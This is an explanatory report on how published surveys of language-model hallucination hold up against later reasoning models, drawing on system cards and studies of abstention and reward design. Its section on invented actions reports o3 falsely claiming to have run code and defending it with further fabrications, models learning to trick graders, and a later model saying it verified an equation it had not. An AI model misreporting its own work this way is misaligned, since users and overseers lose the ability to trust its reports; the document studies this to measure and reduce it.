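# How surveys of language-model hallucination held up after reasoning models and the incentive explanation

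## The surveys and the terms needed to judge them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement from such a model a hallucination. It is typically a reference to an article nobody wrote, or a line in a summary that has no basis in the document. Hallucinations read as fluently as true statements, so users often miss them. The term came from computer vision. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that it first had a favourable sense there, referring to methods that sharpen an image or fill in its missing parts. Researchers on text generation then began using it for a fault.

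Between 2022 and 2024 several groups published surveys of hallucination, long review articles that sort its known causes, ways of measuring it and remedies. Two developments in 2025 bear on whether those surveys still hold. Reports appeared that some reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinated more than their predecessors. Kalai and colleagues also argued, in a preprint that *Nature* published in 2026, that benchmark scoring rewards models for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. How well each survey holds up depends on what it claimed and when.

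### Five surveys and their dates

Ji and colleagues posted the first version of their survey in February 2022, almost ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covered natural language generation, an older field in which engineers built a separate system for each task, such as summarising news, translating, or turning a table of basketball scores into a match report. Most of these systems work from a source, so the survey's general definition of hallucination is content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. The journal version, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2023), appeared under the same title in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 2023. The preprint was revised in February and July 2024 and now has a section on large language models, which a footnote dates to January 2024. The general sections on causes and remedies still cover the earlier field.

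Three surveys of large language models then appeared within ten weeks. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) came first, on 3 September 2023. *Cognitive Mirage* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, gives a task-by-task taxonomy, from machine translation to questions about images, and a short analysis of mechanisms. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) followed on 9 November. In 2024, Tonmoy and colleagues surveyed ways to mitigate hallucination, so their paper matters less for claims about causes.

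Two of the three surveys from autumn 2023 later changed in ways that affect what readers can fairly expect of them. Huang and colleagues posted a second version on 19 November 2024, after *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* had accepted the article. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, almost ten weeks earlier, on 12 September.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) was submitted to the journal *Computational Linguistics* on 4 September 2024, eight days before the release of o1-preview. The revised text followed on 21 May 2025, eight months after o1-preview and five weeks after its successor, o3. The published article cites work from 2025, and its table of results has a column for SimpleQA, a quiz that OpenAI published at the end of October 2024. But the table includes no reasoning models, only GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama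 3.1 and others of that generation.

| Survey | First posted | Text under judgement | Reasoning models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | February 2022 | general sections, 2022 | none |
| Ye and colleagues | September 2023 | September 2023 | none |
| Tonmoy and colleagues | 2024 | first version | none |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2023 | November 2024 | o1-preview |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2023 | journal text, revised May 2025 | o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3 |

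Of the five surveys, the one by Huang and colleagues is the easiest to test because it makes more specific claims than most review articles. This report mainly examines its November 2024 version. It groups the causes of hallucination under explicit headings and matches each remedy to the cause it should remove. Such a claim can fail in two ways, since the supposed cause may not produce hallucinations, or the remedy may not affect that cause.

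### How developers train a chatbot

Most of the surveys' claims about what causes hallucination refer to a stage in building a model, so those stages need a short description.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was pretrained on about two trillion tokens, too many for anyone to check by hand. Most of what a model learns about the world, true or false, comes from this stage.

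Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The Alpaca collection has 52,000 examples, and LIMA has 1,000. The model learns from these examples to respond like a helpful assistant. If every example answers its question confidently, the model also learns to answer confidently, whether or not it learned the relevant facts in pretraining.

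In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's preferences between responses to train a separate reward model that scores responses. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model only approximates what people want, and what people want is only loosely related to what is true. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the reward model will give agreeable answers high scores.

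A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers had been prompting ordinary models to write such chains since 2022, a practice that both Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues discuss. The new element in 2024 was training aimed at the chain. A common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, often in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward if an automatic check finds that its final answer matches the known one. In its basic form, this method checks only the final answer, so a chain with a false statement in the middle still earns the full reward if the final answer is correct. Process supervision, which Zhang and colleagues mention as a remedy for hallucination in reasoning tasks, gives feedback on each step instead.

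Inference is the use of a model after training. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random from the more likely tokens, which makes the text more varied but also leads to more factual errors, according to evidence cited in several of the surveys.

### Causes in data, training and inference

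Huang and colleagues group the causes of hallucination under data, training and inference. Data covers the information the model learned from, which may be false, biased, outdated or missing. Training covers the objectives and methods of pretraining, fine-tuning and human feedback that push a model towards statements its knowledge does not support. Inference covers the decoding rule and failures of reasoning while the model composes an answer.

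The remedies follow the same division, as retrieval shows. Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. Huang and colleagues class it as a remedy for faults in data because it supplies knowledge the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues group remedies by the stage at which a developer applies them, so they put retrieval under inference. Both choices are defensible, but the first implies that retrieval should help where knowledge is missing and do little where hallucination has another cause, and later evidence can test that prediction.

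The other surveys group the causes of hallucination differently. Ji and colleagues use two categories, data and training and inference combined. The main data problem they identify is a mismatch within training pairs. If the reference summary of an article contains a fact that the article lacks, the model learns to add facts. This explanation fits summarisers better than chatbots, which mostly answer without a source article. Ye and colleagues name data collection, a "knowledge gap" and the optimization process. The knowledge gap is roughly a poor fit between how a model stores information and how users ask for it, together with the difficulty of weighing memory against retrieved evidence. *Siren's Song* lists four sources: missing or false knowledge, models' overestimation of their own capacities, a problematic alignment process (alignment here means the fine-tuning and feedback that follow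 pretraining) and the generation strategy.

These lists overlap heavily, and the boundaries between their categories are unclear. When a fine-tuning example teaches a model to state a fact that was not in its pretraining data, Zhang and colleagues count this as an alignment fault, but it could equally be classed as bad data. The classification matters less than whether such examples increase the number of false statements. None of the lists has a category for how developers score models after building them, to which Kalai and colleagues later attributed part of the problem.

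### Two kinds of hallucination

A factuality hallucination is output that conflicts with facts about the world, or that nobody can check against them. A faithfulness hallucination is output that departs from the user's instruction, the text the user supplied, or the model's own earlier statements. Huang and colleagues build their survey on this distinction.

*Siren's Song* divides hallucinations into three kinds, while Huang and colleagues use two. In one of its examples, a model asked for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, names Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. This is a factuality hallucination. In another, a model summarizing a few sentences about a friend named Hill changes the name to Lucas, which Zhang and colleagues classify as a conflict with the input. They classify a third error as a conflict with the context: a model writing about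 the commissioner of the American basketball league correctly calls him Silver, then a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of the previous commissioner. Huang and colleagues' scheme counts both of these conflicts as faithfulness hallucinations.

Either kind can occur without the other. An accurate summary of an article full of errors is faithful but false. A summary can also add true claims that are not in the source, which worried the older field more. Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a news report that says the United States approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the report does not mention,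 that hallucination is extrinsic and may well be true. They also count it as hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's telephone number from its training data, because the number does not occur in the source, though few people would now use the word that way.

Statements that nobody can verify are hard to classify under all of these schemes. Zhang and colleagues count all such statements as factual hallucinations to keep the rule clear, but concede that it fits badly when a user has asked for, say, an idea for a research paper. A strict evaluator and a lenient one can therefore report different numbers of hallucinations in the same responses.

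The distinction also limits what any single piece of evidence can show. Zhang and colleagues observe that most recent research is about factuality, which is what a quiz on obscure facts measures. Such a quiz reveals little about whether a model summarises a contract correctly. If a newer model does worse on it, a survey's claim about summaries may still hold.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A model that lacks an answer can avoid a false statement by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. But Zhang and colleagues list "under-informativeness" among the other faults of language models, and illustrate it with a model that refuses a question it should have been able to handle. A fair measure therefore has to distinguish abstentions from both correct and incorrect answers. SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, does this by marking each response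 as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstentions count as failures. "Hallucination rate" is defined less consistently. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20, its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its hallucination rate is 20 per cent of all questions, 25 per cent of the 80 it attempted, or 50 per cent of the 40 it did not answer correctly. Benchmarks differ in which of these rates they report, so a rate without its denominator is nearly useless for comparing models.

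Whether a guess is worth making depends on the price of an error. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points, the error penalty. A guess that has probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

and it beats an abstention whenever that quantity is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is p > L/(1 + L).

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average under plain accuracy, which has no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0). With a one-point penalty (L = 1), the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. Abstaining earns nothing in either case, so the model does better to guess at L = 0 and to abstain at L = 1. A larger penalty raises the chance of success needed to make a guess worthwhile, from anything above zero at L = 0 to more than 50 per cent at L = 1 and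 more than 75 per cent at L = 3.

The idea of penalising errors predates the 2025 debate. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a table of rewards that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2023 for reinforcement learning. A confident correct answer scores 1, a hedged correct answer 0.5, "I don't know" 0, a hedged wrong answer −2 and a confident wrong answer −4. For confident answers, this is the case L = 4, with a threshold of 80 per cent.

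Hedged answers have the same threshold, because on average they earn 2.5p − 2, half of the 5p − 4 that a confident answer earns. The confident answer therefore earns the most when p is above 80 per cent, and silence earns the most when p is below it. A model that maximised this reward and correctly estimated its own chances would never gain by hedging, which is awkward for a scheme that Zhang and colleagues say is meant partly to get models to express uncertainty. They present the numbers only as an example, and other numbers would make hedging worthwhile.

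All of this assumes that the model's estimate of p is about right. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. A badly calibrated model might give itself a 90 per cent chance of being right on questions it gets right 30 per cent of the time. Even with an open rubric, where the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, such a model will keep answering at L = 1 and lose an average of 0.4 points per question. A penalty can remove the incentive to guess when unsure, but it does not by itself correct overconfidence, which the surveys report plenty of.

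### What a fair verdict requires

This report gives each survey claim one of four verdicts. A claim stands if later evidence, including evidence from reasoning models, agrees with it. It is true but incomplete if it is correct but omits a cause or condition that turned out to matter. It has been overtaken by new systems if it correctly described the models of its day but newer ones behave differently. It was wrong when written if evidence available at the date of that version of the survey already contradicted it, or if the studies behind it never supported it.

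Only "wrong when written" necessarily faults the authors. A survey reports what other people have found, and nobody in 2023 could report an experiment on a model that did not exist. Ye and colleagues, for instance, remark that models produce ineffectual chains of reasoning even when the prompt tells them to think step by step. If a model with a year of training on such chains does better, or fails in some new way, the remark was still a fair description of prompted models from 2023, but a reader in 2026 should no longer rely on it as a description of current systems. Saying only that "the survey got it wrong" does not distinguish a claim that was mistaken from one that has become outdated.

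This leniency has a limit. Authors who test or cite a handful of models and then write about "LLMs" in general have claimed more than they showed, and they could have known that at the time. Such a claim may count as overtaken even though its wording was careless from the start.

An omission is also more serious if the missing material was already in print. Schulman's table shows that people were discussing penalties for wrong answers by 2023. A 2024 survey that doesn't cover how scoring affects guessing therefore left out an idea that was already available, even though the full argument came a year later.

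The dates settle most of the borderline cases. Huang and colleagues could not reasonably be expected to include evidence on o1-preview, because a journal had already accepted their article when the model was ten weeks old. One can expect somewhat more of the journal text of *Siren's Song*, which was still under revision in May 2025 and includes a benchmark newer than o1-preview. It could not reasonably be expected to address the argument of Kalai and colleagues, which appeared in September 2025, three months after *Computational Linguistics* had accepted the text.

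## Reasoning failure as a cause: the o3 reports and after

Huang and colleagues count failed reasoning among the causes of hallucination that arise at inference. A model may have learned every fact a question requires and still answer falsely because it does not connect them. One of their cases is the multi-hop question, which needs two or more facts in sequence. To give the birthplace of a film's director, a model has to identify the director and then find where that person was born. Their other case is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction fails in the other. It may correctly name an actor's mother but fail to name the actor when asked who her son is.

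This claim applies only to facts the model already has. Better reasoning should remove errors that come from failing to connect those facts, but it can do little when a question depends on a fact the model never learned and can't deduce, such as a stranger's date of birth. The reversal curse may be a problem of recall rather than reasoning, since models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

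For faulty logic, Huang and colleagues suggest methods that keep a model's answer consistent with the steps before it. They did not predict that models trained to reason would hallucinate less, but because their survey pairs causes with remedies, readers could easily expect a model that reasons better to make fewer false statements overall. OpenAI's tests of its own reasoning models in April 2025 went against that expectation.

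### The o3 and o4-mini system card

A system card describes a developer's safety tests of a new model. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, dated 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) compared both models with the older o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. Both tests mostly ask for a single fact. The last column of the table is the sum of the two rates that OpenAI published.

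| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 but had twice its hallucination rate. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims and more false ones. It called the effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said the cause needed more research.

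Testing that explanation requires knowing which questions the accuracy and hallucination rates are computed over, and the card leaves this unclear. The simplest reading is that both rates are shares of all questions, so their sum is the share that the model answered. OpenAI describes both quizzes as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, which suggests that it excluded abstentions, but it cannot have excluded them from both rates. The two would then add up to 1 for every model, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 0.63.

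On that reading o3 answered about 92 per cent of the PersonQA questions and o1 about 63 per cent. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1 and ended up with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. With an error penalty of L, the average scores per question are

o3: 0.59 − 0.33L

o1: 0.47 − 0.16L

and they are equal when L = 0.12/0.17, or about 0.7. Below that penalty o3 is the better model, and above it o1 is. At L = 1, where a wrong answer cancels a right one, o1 scores 0.31 and o3 scores 0.26. With the penalty of 4 from Schulman's table, both fall below zero (o1 to −0.17 and o3 to −0.73), and a model that declined every question would beat them.

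The rule for guessing gives the same figure. If the extra answers were guesses at questions that o1 declined, about 41 per cent of them were right (12 of 29), and a guess with that chance of success is worthwhile only while L is below 0.7. The published totals cannot confirm that assumption, because they do not show which questions each model answered. A user who checks each answer before relying on it gains from o3's 12 extra correct answers, but o1 would be better for copying answers unchecked into a biography.

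The choice of denominator has little effect on these conclusions. If accuracy is instead a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones, then o3 answered about 88 per cent of PersonQA questions and o1 about 56 per cent, and the break-even penalty moves from 0.7 to 0.6.

o3's SimpleQA results look worse than OpenAI's word "minor" suggests. The differences between the two models are small, but o3 gave 9 more answers per 100 questions than o1 and only 2 more correct ones. If a correct answer earns one point, o3 scores below o1 once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.3 points. Rounding could put that threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, so o3 would still score lower under a one-point penalty.

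"More claims overall" fits the numbers as a description of what o3 did, but it doesn't explain why o3 answered questions that o1 declined. The share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose on PersonQA, from about 25 per cent for o1 to 36 per cent for o3. A model that answered more of the questions it was unsure about would show this rise even if it knew no less. The reinforcement learning that taught o3 to reason may have made it more willing to answer, but o1 and o3 could also differ in their pretraining data or fine-tuning. Only controlled comparisons of the same model before and after such reinforcement learning can separate these explanations.

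OpenAI gave another explanation for o4-mini's result, which was that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Its own earlier results show that this cannot be the full explanation. For o3-mini, another small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) had reported a PersonQA accuracy of 21.7 per cent and a hallucination rate of 14.8 per cent. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o3-mini answered only 36 or 37 questions in every 100, while o4-mini answered 84. The newer model was more accurate, at 36 per cent, but its hallucination rate was more than three times as high because it answered so many more questions. Knowing less gives a model more chances to be wrong, but o3-mini avoided most of them by not answering.

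The o3-mini card also counts against the idea that reasoning models in general hallucinate more. It includes a model without reasoning training, which OpenAI calls GPT-4o in the text and GPT-4o-mini in the table. That model had a PersonQA hallucination rate of 52.4 per cent, against 27.4 per cent for o1-mini and 14.8 per cent for o3-mini. Its accuracy, 28.4 per cent, was higher than theirs. OpenAI's small reasoning models had therefore been more cautious than this model until o4-mini broke the pattern in April 2025.

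Press coverage focused on the doubling. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post named after the document, thought the change from 0.16 to 0.33 was interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. The passage he quoted on 21 April contains only the PersonQA results, so OpenAI seems to have added SimpleQA later. His caution was reasonable when the evidence was a single unpublished test. The SimpleQA figures, from a test that outsiders can run, have since given the headlines some support, although the rate there rose only from 44 to 51 per cent.

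The o3 figures are weaker evidence against the surveys than they first appear. PersonQA asks for one fact at a time and requires little multi-step reasoning, so o3's errors on it do not contradict Huang and colleagues. A model that never made multi-hop mistakes could still make the same errors. Their claim that reasoning failure causes hallucination is true but incomplete, because they treat a false answer as a failure to work out the right one and leave out the model's earlier decision whether to answer. That decision accounts for most of the difference between o1 and o3.

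### Invented actions

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of o3 and found that it also made up actions it claimed to have taken while working on an answer, a problem that short factual questions could not reveal. In one conversation, o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the resulting numbers into its reply, which it had no means of doing. When users questioned such claims, o3 often invented more details to defend them.

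This is hard to classify under the surveys' schemes. The statement is false, so it could count as a factuality hallucination, but it can't be checked against an encyclopaedia. It also doesn't come from a missed link between two facts. One explanation Transluce offered is that o-series models lose their chain of thought from earlier turns, so when a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, it no longer has that information and makes up a plausible account. Longer reasoning would not fix this, because it would not recover the lost chain of thought.

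Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions, say it had finished tasks it had not, or fabricate prior experiences. It suggested as a cause that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. For GPT-5's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them.

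gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses much less often than o3. When the testers broke the browsing tool, o3 responded deceptively 61 per cent of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11 per cent. When they asked about charts but removed the images, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent. On coding tasks with an obstacle that no model could overcome, they were 47 and 17 per cent. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of tasks, so these tests mainly measure how well it learned what it was trained to do. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test that includes questions that are ill-posed or have no answer. There, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53 per cent of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 44 per cent for o3.

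Later models still made false reports of their work. In its card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated from simulated ChatGPT conversations that the model would be about 30 per cent less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. But while monitoring its own staff's use, OpenAI found a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. It had done neither, and its script had inserted the known result.

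The rate had fallen again by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks selected to provoke dishonesty. When a search tool was unavailable, it failed to admit this about a tenth as often. OpenAI notes that these tests exaggerate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, but it tested both models under the same conditions.

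### Factuality in later system cards

The rise in false factual claims did not continue with GPT-5. It is harder to say how far it has reversed since, because OpenAI changed its tests. The hallucination sections of the system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not include PersonQA, the test where the rise was largest.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched from quizzes to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them for errors. The models under test could also browse the web, so the results reflect more than what each model had memorised.

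| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are the models without long reasoning. On this test, o3's claims were no less reliable than GPT-4o's. But o3 made more claims per response, so slightly more of its responses contained a major error, which again fits OpenAI's explanation from April. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had a share of incorrect claims almost two thirds lower than o3's, while making nearly as many correct ones. Its error rate was also less than half that of gpt-5-main, so a model can evidently reason at length and still hallucinate less than a faster model from the same family.

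The absolute levels are less certain than the ranking. When OpenAI had people check the grader's verdicts, they agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Even if that is right, a figure such as 4.5 per cent has a large margin of error. The same grader assessed all four models, so it would have to be strongly biased towards one of them to produce a threefold difference.

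With browsing switched off, gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 depends on the task. OpenAI asked for long answers, including biographies of notable people, and had o3 list and fact-check the claims. Gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. On SimpleQA, the gain was slight. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent for o3 to 55 per cent for gpt-5-thinking, and the hallucination rate fell from 46 to 40 per cent. If those are shares of all questions, gpt-5-thinking declined about 5 per cent and o3 declined none. The largest change on SimpleQA was in the small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained far more than o4-mini.

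The results on the two kinds of task probably differ because a model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of without readers noticing, whereas a model answering a quiz question about that date has to know it, guess or abstain. Gpt-5-thinking seems to be much better than o3 at choosing what to assert, but only slightly better informed.

Even results on a single test need care when they come from different documents. In April, OpenAI reported a SimpleQA accuracy of 49 per cent and a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for o3. In August, it reported 54 and 46 per cent for a model of the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of released models and may differ from those published at launch. The five-point drop in o3's hallucination rate is almost as large as the seven-point rise from o1 to o3 in the April card. The published figures for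 gpt-5-thinking are better than o1's on both accuracy (55 against 47 per cent) and hallucination (40 against 44 per cent), but they come from different cards, and a four-point gap is too small to rely on.

Progress after GPT-5 was uneven. Aigazine, a news site, reported figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, again on prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT use. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1 per cent for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. The share of responses with at least one major error also rose and then fell, from 7.3 to 8.8 to 5.8 per cent. If this second-hand account is accurate, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5.

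Those numbers also show why results from different cards cannot be read as one series. The share of incorrect claims for the reasoning version of GPT-5 fell from 4.5 per cent in its own card to 1.1 per cent in this later comparison, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8 to 7.3 per cent. The same test would be unlikely to move the two measures so far in opposite directions, so the prompts, the grading or both must have been different.

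For GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI switched to testing on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often. OpenAI attributed the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. This is a milder form of the o3 pattern, since the extra claims nearly cancelled the gain in accuracy per claim.

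The choice of conversations also favours newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that a set built from existing failures should give any new model a small edge. The sample includes older models' known mistakes but not the new model's characteristic ones, which no user has had a chance to flag. Selection may therefore explain part of the 23 per cent gain, and could explain all of the 3 per cent gain because it is so small.

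The same caution applies to the next two models. OpenAI reported that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had reported. Selection distorts the second measure most. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI claimed substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but stressed that rates on such error-prone conversations are much higher than in normal use. It found the largest improvement at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the gain.

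Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview show that a strong model need not answer as freely as o3 did. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, Anthropic tested it in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It answered 12.1 per cent of the questions incorrectly and answered that it was unsure on 55.2 per cent. If the rest of its answers were correct, it was right on about 33 per cent of all the questions and about 73 per cent of those it attempted. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, it answered 70.2 per cent correctly. Neither result is comparable with the o3 figures because the questions are different, but its pattern of answers on the multilingual test is closer to o1's on PersonQA than to o3's.

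## Fine-tuning and human feedback as causes: the effect of training for reasoning

OpenAI's figures can't show why o3 answered questions that o1 declined, because the two models may differ in more than their training for reasoning. Researchers outside the company have since compared open models before and after such training. These comparisons test another of the surveys' claims, that training after pretraining teaches models to hallucinate.

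### The surveys' account of training

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes three training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuning can cause hallucination. One is that it can train a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining. They cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models struggle to learn new facts from fine-tuning examples and hallucinate more as they learn them. For example, if an annotator writes a detailed answer about a chemist who never appeared in the pretraining data, the model learns little about the chemist but learns to answer such questions with details it has no basis for.

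Their other reason is that traditional fine-tuning forces the model to answer every question and gives it no examples of expressing uncertainty, which leaves it with what they call an inability to reject.

Human feedback is blamed for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user rather than tell the truth. Huang and colleagues cite studies of models' internal activations, which suggest that a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters and reward models both sometimes prefer an agreeable response to a truthful one.

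The studies of reasoning models test the claim about forced answers and examine training for reasoning, which the three-stage scheme leaves out. They do not test the claims about new facts and sycophancy, so those claims still rest on their original evidence.

### How a right-or-wrong reward treats abstention

In its basic form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention receives the same reward as a wrong answer.

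The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and an automatic check gives each a reward. The training algorithm compares each reward with the actual or estimated average for that problem. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

A model might attempt a hard problem eight times, saying it doesn't know in four attempts and answering in the other four, with one answer correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. The correct attempt is 7/8 above the average, and each of the other seven is 1/8 below it. The four abstentions therefore total -4/8, while the four answers total +4/8 because the correct one outweighs the three wrong ones. The update makes the model more likely to answer next time, although three of its four answers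 were wrong.

The same result holds for any problem on which an answer has some chance of being right. This follows from the guessing rule with an error penalty of zero, although here the rule affects how the model learns to behave rather than its score on a test. When an answer has no chance of being right, answering and abstaining earn the same reward, so training does not favour abstention on any problem.

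The choice of problems adds to the effect. An automatic check needs a known answer, so the training sets normally contain only problems that have one, and "I don't know" is never the best response. The model may carry the habit of always answering over to questions without an answer, even though training leaves them out, because the same parameters produce all its responses.

Huang and colleagues' account of sycophancy under human feedback does not cover training with a check that only compares final answers, because a model cannot flatter such a check. The check also cannot reward an honest "I don't know" over a confident mistake, whereas a human rater can prefer the honest answer and a reward model can learn that preference.

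### Refusals before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether the habit carries over. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama, by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before and after training, they measured how often each model refused questions that have no answer. These were 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located) and 246 competition problems altered to make them unsolvable.

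Refusals fell for every model on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of the word problems before training and 8 per cent after. The final refusal rate was 9 per cent or less in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. The results on factual questions matter most, because the training contained only mathematics.

In one of their examples, the original problem has consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Someone erases one of them, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so many answers are possible. After standard training, the model assumed that there had been 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and answered 37. The main problem was that it made up the missing information, rather than its arithmetic.

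Song and colleagues attribute the drop to a reward that favours definite answers even where abstention would be better. A variation on their experiment supports this explanation. Their reward function was set up to reward refusing an unanswerable problem, but the standard training set contained none. When they replaced a tenth of the set with unanswerable problems, the same Qwen model refused 85 per cent of the word problems. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase refusal as well as reduce it, depending on which responses earn the reward.

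The headline figure in their paper is a fall in refusals of more than 80 per cent, but the models' refusal rates, averaged over the tests, started at between 0 and 20 per cent, so a large relative fall can be a small absolute one. The scoring was also strict, counting a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box. A model that explained why the problem had no solution, but did not use those words, counted as hallucinating.

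*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a looser definition of abstention and a much wider range of questions. It has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, as does any other reply that points out the uncertainty. A language model marked the replies, and its marks matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

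One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that training for reasoning concentrates on. In some cases the final answer left out doubt that the chain of thought had expressed.

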